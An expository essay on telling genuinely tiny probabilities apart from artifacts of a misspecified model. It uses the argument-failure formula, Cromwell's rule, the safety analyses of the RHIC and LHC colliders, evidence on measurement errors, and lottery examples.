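# Separating genuinely tiny probabilities from artifacts of a misspecified model

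## What an extreme probability says when its model may be wrong

An extreme probability is one very close to 0 or 1. Physicists, engineers, insurers and forecasters routinely produce such numbers, such as a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment causes a disaster or a 99.9999% chance that a system runs without failing. They rarely get them by counting, because almost no one has observed a billion trials. They calculate them from a model, which is a set of assumptions that implies a probability, and the number holds only if the assumptions do. Statisticians, philosophers and risk analysts have therefore asked when an extreme probability is a fact about the world and when it is only a limit of the model. The problem is the same at both ends of the scale, because a probability near 0 that something happens is a probability near 1 that it does not.

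In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), Scott Alexander describes an election-forecasting website whose statistical model uses polls and demographic data to calculate a chance of more than 999,999,999 in a billion that the incumbent wins. Alexander thought a reader who knows nothing else about the race should be much less confident than that. Modellers sometimes misunderstand what they are modelling, programmers leave bugs in their code, and staff mistype results when they post them. Each of these errors happens more often than once in a billion times, and any of them could produce a forecast that has nothing to do with the election. Alexander separated confidence inside the argument, which is the figure the argument yields, from confidence outside it, which also allows for the chance that the argument is bad. The inside figure is the model's probability, and the outside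 figure is the all-in probability, which a person should use when betting.

Most statistical models contain adjustable numbers, called parameters, and each setting of the parameters describes one way the data might arise. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified if some setting matches the process that generates the data, and misspecified if no setting does. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, depict the same idea as a region of hypotheses with the truth outside it. In their example, an analyst fits a curve through scattered points and assumes that the scatter follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The real distribution has heavier tails, so the model gives points far from the curve too low a probability. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because the fitted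 distribution is still Gaussian. The relative error is largest for the points furthest out, which are the ones with extreme probabilities.

Kato and colleagues hold that every model of a real phenomenon is misspecified to some degree. If so, it is more useful to ask whether a model is adequate for estimating a particular probability than whether it is true. A Gaussian can be adequate for the middle of a distribution but useless for its tail. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) explains that the best model in a misspecified class can be either overconfident or underconfident.

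More evidence usually corrects a bad prior, but it helps less when the model itself may be wrong. A prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, gives an example in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, on the site Read the Sequences. Someone rolls a die out of sight. If it shows a 1, a bell rings with probability 20%; otherwise, the bell rings with probability 10%. The prior odds on a 1 are 1 to 5. The bell rings, which is twice as probable under a 1, so the posterior odds are 2 to 5, or a probability of about 29%. After enough bells, two people who began with different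 priors will reach similar posteriors. But this assumes that the 20% and the 10%, which are part of the model, are correct. According to Jewson's review, more data reduces the influence of the prior but generally cannot repair a misspecified model.

### From the model's probability to the all-in probability

The correction Alexander had in mind has an exact form. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked it out for scientific reports on catastrophic risks. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the report's argument is sound. If A is false there has been an argument failure: a flaw in the theory, the model or the calculation. The catastrophe can occur while the argument is sound, or it can occur while the argument is flawed, and there is no third way and no overlap. So the probability of X is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases. The probability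 that two things both hold is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Hence

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where the upright bar reads "given". What readers want is P(X). What the report supplies is P(X | A), the model's probability, and the other terms are missing from it. A careful report can allow for the failure of some of its parts, for instance by proving the same point in two ways, but no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. That takes a second argument about the first.

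Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. A reader thinks the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 to the total probability, which is still about one in a billion. The case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

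Keeping the reader's two guesses fixed and varying the report's figure shows where the correction bites.

| Model's probability | All-in probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | just over 1 in a million |
| 0 | 1 in a million |

The second term of the formula sets a minimum for the all-in probability. Refining the model can lower its own probability to 10⁻¹² or even zero, but the all-in probability will stay at one in a million until somebody finds a reason to trust the argument more. The same term also sets a maximum. Suppose the election forecast has one chance in a thousand of being worthless, and that in that case the incumbent's chances are even. The incumbent then loses with a probability of at least one in two thousand, so the reader cannot reasonably put the incumbent's chance of winning above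 99.95%, even if the model's figure is higher.

This matters little for moderate probabilities, a point the statistician Dennis Lindley had made long before with the same formula. In Lindley (1980), *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, M stands for the model being true. If the model has only a small probability ε of being false, treating it as true changes any probability by less than 2ε, so a scientist may work with a simple model until the data cast doubt on it. If ε is one in a thousand, the error is less than 0.002. An error that small hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether the chance of rain is 10% or 30%, but the 0.002 limit is two million times as large as a probability of one in a billion.

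When a model gives a probability close to zero, a flaw in the model probably means that the true probability is higher, because practically any other value is larger. For probabilities in general, Ord and colleagues accept that the true value could as easily be lower. Any argument might be flawed, but they point out that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If each of two arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two teams that share a theory or a data set can be wrong for the same reason.

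P(not A) can at least be informed by records of past mistakes, such as the rate at which journals retract papers, but P(X | not A) is harder to estimate. In the example it was one in a thousand. A reader who thought the catastrophe had only a one-in-a-million chance even under a flawed argument would get an all-in probability of about two in a billion, close to the report's figure. So the thousandfold increase is not a general correction factor, and some tiny probabilities, like that of winning a lottery, are well founded. The adjustment is always small in absolute terms, so its importance also depends on the stakes. Ord and colleagues remark that an extra one-in-a-million chance deserves attention when the outcome is a billion deaths, but not when it is a house fire.

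### Cromwell's rule

The last row of the table covers a report that declares an event impossible. Such a report shows only that the event is impossible if the argument is sound, so the all-in probability can still be positive. Lindley wanted a rule to stop people from adopting the report's zero as their own probability. In a 1980 paper, he proposed that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should have probability zero. He suggested naming the requirement after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650 and begged its leaders to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

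The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the evidence, so if the prior is 0, the posterior is 0 whatever the evidence. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point in odds, where 0 to 1 multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio is still 0 to 1. A prior of 1 cannot change either, because it puts 0 on the opposite hypothesis. Lindley found it "unreasonably rigid" to hold out against all possible evidence. He also saw harm to science as a whole, because if one scientist denies with certainty what another thinks possible, no experiment can settle the matter between them.

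The rule is closely related to what philosophers call Regularity, the norm that any logically consistent proposition should get a probability above 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a serious objection to Regularity. A person who knows nothing about a coin's bias might spread belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1, so that the probability of the bias lying in an interval is the interval's length. The proposition that the coin is exactly fair corresponds to an interval of length zero, so it gets probability 0, yet nothing seems wrong with this person's opinions. Lindley's version avoids the objection because, for continuous quantities, he asked only that the probability density be above 0 everywhere. Every interval of values, however short, then keeps some probability, as it does when belief is spread evenly.

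Lindley exempted logic from Cromwell's rule. He wrote that it is sensible to give probability 0.1 to the millionth digit of π being a 7 before anyone does the calculation. Afterwards the probability is 0 or 1, and the rule does not apply. According to *Cromwell's Law*, on the website Understanding Uncertainty, his later book *Understanding Uncertainty* keeps the exemption, reserving probability 1 for what logic can show to be true and 0 for what logic can show to be false.

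Yudkowsky would drop the exemption and stop counting 0 and 1 as probabilities. He converts probabilities to log odds, so that the distance between two degrees of confidence is the amount of evidence needed to get from one to the other. On this scale, which he measures in decibels, 0.9999 is about 40 and 0.99999 is about 50. That step is bigger than the one from 0.502 to 0.503, although the difference in probability is far smaller. Certainty is at infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can reach it. Yudkowsky acknowledges in the Read the Sequences essay that standard theorems assume the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1, and that they would have to be derived again without that assumption. He replies that we can't be infinitely certain even that a die will show a number from 1 to 6, because it might land on its edge.

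That reply works for dice but not for logic. "The die shows a six or it does not" is true even if the die lands on its edge. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so it must have probability 1 as long as the probabilities of the possibilities sum to 1. A more modest version of the proposal survives, because a person can be unsure of having proved a theorem even if the theorem itself is certain. Lindley spoke of "accurate" calculations, and people are never quite sure that theirs are. Somebody who runs a program to find the millionth digit of π should allow for a bug, and can do so with the total-probability formula by letting A stand for "the program is correct".

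Cromwell's rule forbids probabilities of 0 and 1 but sets no minimum above 0. A prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ obeys it, yet raising that prior to even odds would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁰⁰, which no one will ever come across in practice. Someone with such a prior therefore behaves exactly like someone who began at 0. The same goes for an analyst who admits that a model might be wrong but puts the chance at 10⁻³⁰. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that the basic norms of Bayesian reasoning, even with Regularity added, allow priors under which a person never generalises from experience. Cromwell's rule keeps the term for argument failure in the formula, but the size of that term has to be determined some other way.

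### Uncertainty inside the model and uncertainty about it

A reported margin of error usually covers uncertainty about a model's parameters, but not the other ways the result could be wrong. Ord and colleagues give the example of an asteroid that might hit the Earth. An analyst who is unsure of its position, speed and mass can let each of them vary within the model. Varying them doesn't show whether the model can safely ignore the pull of the other planets. Ord and colleagues consider even the usual division into parameter and model uncertainty too coarse, since the underlying theory might be inadequate or somebody might have made an arithmetic mistake.

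Lindley uses a long string of zeros and ones to show how the two kinds of uncertainty differ. One scientist is certain that each symbol is an independent toss of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, this scientist still assigns a probability of one half to the next symbol being a 1. A second scientist treats the chance of a 1 as an unknown parameter and learns it from the string, which is a clear improvement. But if the string alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 without a break, the second scientist counts as many ones as zeros and still assigns a probability of one half, even though anyone looking at the string would predict the next symbol.

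After a thousand alternating symbols, the second scientist's 95% interval for the parameter, calculated within the model, runs from about 0.47 to 0.53. The same model gives a probability of less than one in 10³⁰⁰ that the next thousand symbols will also alternate, although any onlooker would expect them to. A model in which each symbol depends on the one before can account for alternation but not for a string that repeats 011, which needs a richer model. Lindley observed that each model in this series gives zero density to possibilities that the next one needs, and so breaks Cromwell's rule. He advised working with a simple model, giving it a probability near one but not at one, and being ready to give it up.

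Kato and colleagues describe a self-driving car that approaches a fork and has to predict a path. The right prediction has two peaks, one for each road, but a Gaussian has only one, so the model averages the two roads and steers the car between them. Estimating the uncertainty in the model's parameters would not reveal this error. Comparing several separately trained models typically wouldn't either, because such models usually belong to the same class and share the faulty assumption.

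An improbable observation is not enough to show that a model is wrong, since any particular long string of symbols is improbable. Lindley compares an alternating string of 1s and 0s with one that has 1s in the prime-numbered places and 0s in the composite-numbered places. Strings of the same length are equally improbable under the coin-tossing model. The first would make a scientist drop the model, because a plausible alternative explains it. Lindley could see no plausible alternative that would explain the second, and he concluded that the scientist could only record an odd coincidence. Evidence counts against a model by favouring a rival that somebody has thought of. "Not A" in the total-probability formula consists mostly of rivals that nobody has thought of, which is why P(X | not A) is so hard to estimate.

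## Particle colliders: a one-in-a-billion risk, if the argument is sound

Particle colliders accelerate beams of particles almost to the speed of light and smash them together so that physicists can study what comes out. Physicists have published calculations of whether experiments at two of these machines could destroy the Earth. One is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, east of New York City, which collided gold nuclei. The other is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which collides protons and sometimes lead nuclei. These calculations are a good test of the idea of argument failure because the estimated risks are tiny and other physicists publicly criticized the reasoning in detail.

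At RHIC the most discussed danger was strange matter. Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and nobody knows whether small lumps of it, called strangelets, can be stable. A positively charged strangelet would repel other nuclei and sit harmlessly in whatever solid it landed in. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei and might absorb them. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how it could keep growing until it had turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

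Another fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If so, a violent enough collision might start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. At the LHC, attention shifted to black holes. In Einstein's theory, gravity between two particles is far too weak for the LHC to make one, but in some theories with extra dimensions of space it is strong enough. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, but no experiment has yet observed this process, and the worry was that a black hole might instead last and grow.

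### The cosmic-ray argument

The usual reply is that collisions this energetic already happen in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some of them strike the Earth with more energy than any collider can supply. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), by CERN's own safety group, estimates that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have hit the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was expected to record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over the collider's planned life. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of roughly a hundred thousand LHC programmes.

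Dar and colleagues described a gap in this comparison for RHIC. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever the collision creates flies on at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would almost certainly break up before it slowed down enough to absorb anything. In a collider the beams meet head-on, and a strangelet could come out nearly at rest. If strangelets only form in that way, the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, is no evidence about RHIC.

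Dar and colleagues therefore considered head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in interstellar gas until the gas formed a new star, which would eventually explode. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and they assumed that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. This implied that the chance of making a slow strangelet in one collision was below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC planned 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk came to less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. They concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, although a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year over that period amounts to one expected disaster.

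The figure is an upper bound, so the true risk may be far lower or zero. How low the bound can go depends on how much natural evidence is available. When Dar and colleagues applied the same reasoning to lead collisions at the LHC, the safety margin shrank by a factor of about 50,000, because cosmic rays with that much energy are much rarer. That would put the bound near one in 10,000 a year. They added that the margin improves by eleven orders of magnitude if collisions between iron nuclei make strangelets as easily as collisions between lead nuclei, but that stronger bound is only as reliable as the assumption behind it.

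The physicist Adrian Kent made this point in general form: anyone who claims that a risk is below some tiny figure must be at least that sure of every hypothesis behind the claim. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for ways the supernova argument could fail. If strangelets last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, those from RHIC could destroy the Earth, while nearly all those from space would decay before any star swept them up. The number of supernovae would then not be evidence that RHIC is safe. Kent did not claim that this scenario was likely, and did not address the theoretical reasons for doubting that dangerous strangelets exist.

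*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified a different flaw in arguments from the Earth's survival. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any remaining observers would see no such catastrophe in their own past, just as we see none in ours. Ord and colleagues note that RHIC had by then been running for five years on a safety case that overlooked this.

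The flaw is more serious for some dangers than for others. If strangelets were destroying distant stars, astronomers would still be alive to see it, so the flaw has little effect on the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹. It does apply to vacuum decay, because we could not see a bubble spreading at the speed of light before it reached us. As late as 2008, Ellis and colleagues still cited the universe's continued existence as evidence that cosmic rays do not make vacuum bubbles.

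Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by using the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, before catastrophes had done much damage. From estimates of how many habitable planets formed at each time, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes sterilise a planet less than about once in a billion years. They then used the claim in RHIC's official safety review that nature triggers such events at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do. Dividing the natural rate by a thousand gave a risk from accelerators of at most 10⁻¹² a year.

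Kent found fault with the repair too. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent showed that if catastrophes only strike planets that already exist, and do so at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve doesn't depend on when it formed. The rate then can't be inferred from the Earth's age. The inference works only if catastrophes also stop planets from forming, as vacuum decay would. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay. Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand. The safety review supported only a factor of ten on sufficiently cautious assumptions, and nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being right was small compared with 10⁻¹².

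The 99.9% confidence level raises a similar difficulty. If catastrophes happened about once every billion years, roughly one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. One in a thousand is a billion times the final figure of 10⁻¹², so the evidence excludes higher rates with far less certainty than that figure suggests.

### How often careful work goes wrong

To estimate the chance of argument failure, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In their asteroid example, Newton's mechanics would be the theory. The model applies it to particular bodies and settles which of them to include, and the calculations work out the result. Theory and model need only be adequate for the question. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, the probability that the argument is sound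 is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The last factor carries no condition because arithmetic is right or wrong whatever it is about.

Theory, model and calculation have each failed in serious work. Theory failed when Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. It is over a hundred times older, but Kelvin could not have included radioactive heating because physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity. The model failed in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers understood the theory but left out a reaction of lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Calculation failed in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

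Error rates are harder to find than examples of errors. Ord and colleagues start with a large biomedical database, in which journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 100 and 1,000 in 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues reason that physicists are more careful and have more time to check, and think a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per simple calculation is not unreasonable.

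They then count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' derivation. Even if each step has only one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. That is more than a million times the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹. The chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about one in 1.5 million for the flawed case to add no more than the bound to the overall probability of disaster.

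These rates don't apply directly to the collider argument. A rounding error in a medical paper seldom overturns its conclusion, and Dar and colleagues made pessimistic choices throughout, so their argument can tolerate small errors. But a paper can also be badly wrong without being retracted. Physics provides more direct evidence, because experimenters measure the same quantity repeatedly and state how far off they might be.

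*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) includes two striking examples of discrepancies in physical measurements. In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using a faulty value for the viscosity of air. His result was off by only 0.6%, but that was three times its standard deviation, and the error went undetected for 15 years. In particle physics, six measurements of one parameter agreed reasonably well before 1973. Later, more accurate measurements have consistently differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explains why.

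Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, checked how typical such cases are by collecting 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined stated uncertainty. If scientists judge their uncertainties well and errors follow a bell curve, this ratio should exceed five for about six pairs in ten million.

| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 units | Differ by more than 5 units |
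|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

The bell curve is wrong by a factor of four to eight at two units, and by a factor of tens of thousands or more at five units. The scientists knew roughly how large their errors usually were, but not how often very large ones occurred. In Bailey's judgement, even national laboratories that regularly compare their methods don't do much better than one five-unit miss in a thousand. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value for the strength of gravity that was 50 units from the accepted one, and the team took eight years to find the mistaken assumption about its apparatus.

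This evidence counts against any tiny probability derived by assuming that errors follow a bell curve. It also makes it hard to believe that one argument in physics, however careful, has less than one chance in a billion of being wrong. But it doesn't measure how often safety arguments fail, because a measurement can miss by five units and still be right to within 1%, and a safety margin of a million would easily absorb that error.

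### What the Large Hadron Collider's safety case has to achieve

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues turn the problem round. They don't estimate the risk, but ask what someone would have to believe for the risk to be acceptable. They count the loss as 6.5 billion deaths, the world population at the time, and leave out future generations. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths as the price of the experiment. The all-in probability of disaster then has to be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The flawed case alone must stay under this limit:

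P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

Ord and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that only one in 10,000 arguments of this apparent quality has a serious error. Dividing by 10⁻⁴ gives P(X | not A) ≤ 0.0015, so someone who learned that the safety argument was flawed would still have to put the chance of disaster at no more than 0.15%. If one in 1,000 such arguments has a serious error, the limit drops to 0.015%. They thought it too bold to assume such low values without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

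*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the safety case for the LHC changed several times. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might. CERN responded in a 2003 report that any black hole would evaporate by Hawking radiation, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned Hawking radiation. Johnson also cites a magazine interview in which CERN's chief scientific officer said that its officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small, which violates Cromwell's rule.

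### Three arguments in a row

The next version of the case was much stronger because it no longer depended on a single line of reasoning. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) first argue that a black hole made in a collider should decay in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Quantum mechanics allows any decay that no conservation law forbids, and no conservation law would stop a black hole formed from ordinary particles from turning back into them.

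If that is wrong and the black holes are stable, most would carry an electric charge, since they form from charged quarks. Charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would slow down in matter and stop inside the Earth or, if heavier, inside the Sun. Both have survived for billions of years, so a stable black hole could threaten the Earth only if it also lost its charge quickly.

A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, whereas a slow one made at the LHC might stay inside the Earth. Giddings and Mangano calculate how fast it would grow, which depends on the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong. If that distance is under about 200 ångströms (an atom is about one ångström in radius), the black hole would take longer to become dangerous than the solar system will last. If it is over about 15 ångströms, black holes from cosmic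 rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral ones, but astronomers see such stars that are more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap between about 15 and 200 ångströms, so neither calculation has to be exact.

If each of these three arguments had one chance in a hundred of failing, and they failed independently, all of them would fail together one time in a million. But they are not fully independent, because a single mistake, such as a wrong idea of what a microscopic black hole is, could undermine all of them. If the chance of such a mistake were one in 10,000, the chance of all three failing would be just over one in 10,000, about a hundred times higher than if they were independent. A fourth argument would hardly help unless it avoided that mistake.

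Giddings and Mangano acknowledge that black hole decay and loss of charge rest on similar quantum principles. This connection is reassuring because the dangerous scenario needs black holes that don't decay but do lose their charge, and if the principles fail for one process they probably fail for the other. The argument from old stars draws on different knowledge, mainly astronomy and the behaviour of ordinary matter around a source of gravity, so it adds the most protection. But it relies on the same estimates of cosmic rays as the argument about charge.

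The reviewers were less independent of one another than the arguments were. Mangano worked at CERN and belonged to the five-member group that wrote its safety review. Four of the five were in CERN's Theory Division. Repeated review by people who think alike can add very little. In 2007 an LHC magnet unit broke apart in a test. According to Johnson, the director of the American laboratory that had built it admitted that the designers had missed "some very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews had missed it too. If each review had independently had a one in ten chance of missing the flaw, the chance of all four missing it would have been one in 10,000.

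Johnson reports the most extreme number in the debate from a talk by Mangano, who estimated that if dangerous black holes were possible, one particular white dwarf would have had less than a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of surviving. That figure assumes the model is correct, but the chance that astronomers have misjudged something about the star or the cosmic rays that hit it is far larger, and the overall probability depends on that chance.

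### Objections to the method

The objection that more uncertainty could just as well lower the risk fails for estimates very close to zero, but it is stronger for upper bounds, which most collider figures are. A flaw in the proof that a risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ doesn't show that the risk is above that figure. The reader must then rely on the rest of physics, which might support an even lower estimate.

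Ord and colleagues argue that their method doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. No plausible mechanism connects the two, they say, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world and the risks cancel. Some physicists similarly joked that quantum mechanics gives the LHC a minuscule chance of producing dragons. Johnson replies that the critics relied on a specific mechanism, taken from published theories, that applied to this machine, and not on the fact that quantum mechanics allows almost anything. That separates the LHC from the pencil, though it doesn't settle how much weight a remote mechanism deserves when the stakes are enormous.

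Ord and colleagues also apply their method to itself. In the earlier example, the method raised a report's figure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the average is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, so even someone who gives the method only a 10% chance of being right should raise the report's figure a hundredfold.

A harder objection is that P(X | not A) is guesswork. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" of its value. It also depends on what counts as a flaw. If A means that every step is right, flaws are common but mostly harmless, because an error in the white dwarf calculation doesn't affect the argument from decay. If A means that at least one of the three arguments holds, failure is much rarer but more worrying. Rates of retraction and arithmetic error concern the first kind of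 failure, while the intuition that 0.15% is a bold figure fits the second. Multiplying the probability of the first kind by the danger of the second overstates the risk.

Even if all three arguments failed, a disaster would still need extra dimensions of a suitable size, and black holes that form, last, lose their charge and grow. A physicist could reasonably put the chance of all that well below 0.15%, so the calculation doesn't show that the LHC was too dangerous to run. It shows that the case for running it rested partly on a judgement about how unlikely the disaster was before anyone analysed it, and the safety reports contain no numerical estimate of that likelihood.

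### What the years of operation show

The LHC has been colliding protons at close to its full design energy since 2015 without destroying the Earth, but this rules out very little. If the risk were one in 10,000 a year, the machine would still get through ten years safely 99.9% of the time. At one in a billion a year, it would almost always get through them, so ten safe years barely help us distinguish the two risks. Tegmark and Bostrom's point also applies, since nobody would be left to record a failure. Some of the disasters would also be slow. Johnson notes that, on Giddings and Mangano's analysis, a black hole might need 300,000 years to consume the Earth if there were one extra dimension.

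Physicists learn more from the particles that the collisions produce. RHIC's results let Ellis and colleagues check assumptions that the original safety case could not test. The particles appeared in the proportions expected from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, and a few tens of billions of degrees would be enough to break up a strangelet. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making one to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace. RHIC's experiments with copper, which is close to iron, supported the Moon argument's assumption that collisions between iron nuclei resemble those between gold nuclei. The particles' speeds also fitted the assumptions of the original review. Ellis and colleagues expected about a thousand collisions between lead nuclei to be enough for a first test of the furnace model at the LHC.

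## Lotteries, asteroids and satellites: when a tiny probability can be trusted

A lottery that sells 100 million tickets and picks one winner gives each ticket a chance of one in 100 million. Doubts about the lottery hardly change that figure, whereas doubts about the safety argument for a collider kept the overall risk of disaster well above the physicists' figure. The lottery's mechanism is simple and public, and every draw tests it. If each ticket had a chance of one in a million, a typical draw would produce about 100 winners, and the organisers would notice at once. People can rarely check such a tiny probability by counting, but they can here because a single draw amounts to 100 million trials.

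Suppose a buyer suspects that one lottery in a thousand is rigged, but has no idea which ticket the cheats have picked. If the draw is rigged, the buyer's ticket still has one chance in 100 million of being the one they picked. Both terms of the total-probability formula then contain the same tiny probability, so the total is also one in 100 million. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander makes the same point about a player called Bob, since a fixed lottery is no more likely to be fixed in Bob's favour than in anyone else's. The buyer also couldn't consistently raise the chance of every ticket, because the chances have to add up to one.

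A safety argument has no such symmetry. If the argument fails, the reader has to return to their earlier estimate of the probability, which need not be as small as one in a billion. For Alexander's election forecast, that earlier estimate is roughly even odds.

Even the probability of winning a lottery depends on what counts as winning. Alexander imagines the organiser of a lottery with a billion players declaring everyone a winner and splitting the jackpot among them. That is probably more likely than Bob winning in the ordinary way, so if it counts as a win, it accounts for most of Bob's chance.

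Some calculations look like lottery odds but aren't based on a known mechanism. Alexander quotes a creationist website that puts the probability of a living cell assembling by chance at one in 10 to the power 4,478,296, and concludes that a designer must have made it. Alexander accepts that the arithmetic is probably right, but the calculation assumes that proteins came together completely at random. Ruling that out wouldn't show that life needed a designer. The number is so extreme because the calculation leaves out every other way life could have begun.

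### The case for very high confidence

*Advancing Certainty*, a post by komponisto on the discussion site LessWrong, defends extreme probabilities much more broadly. It responds to a test that Yudkowsky proposed. He doubted that he could make a million statements as authoritative as "the Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. If he couldn't, one in a million is too low a probability for the disaster.

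Komponisto replied that we should picture the test as a computer that holds the person's model of the world and calculates a million probabilities in a few seconds, rather than as a person who talks for months and eventually slips up from exhaustion. The result then depends only on how good the model is. Komponisto also held that doubt needs reasons as much as belief does. If past scientists made mistakes, we should find out why and correct our methods, after which their failures are weaker evidence that we are wrong. On this view, someone who rejects a careful calculation only because "science has been wrong before" is trusting a vague unease over the evidence.

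In the comments under the post on confidence levels, Alexander disagreed, arguing that even if today's physicists know about Kelvin's mistake and won't repeat it, Kelvin may well have known about earlier scientists' mistakes too. Today's physicists should therefore be compared with past scientists who had also learned from their predecessors, and those scientists still went wrong. Alexander suggested checking whether the best physicists of 1950 predicted the next fifty years better than those of 1850 had. Alexander had also just taken a calibration test and missed two out of ten questions answered with 96% confidence.

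Komponisto is right that the claim of a minimum level of doubt needs support, and Bailey's evidence on measurement errors provides some. Even national laboratories that regularly compare their methods make very large errors far more often than a bell curve predicts. Nobody can work out how many unknown mistakes remain just by correcting the known ones.

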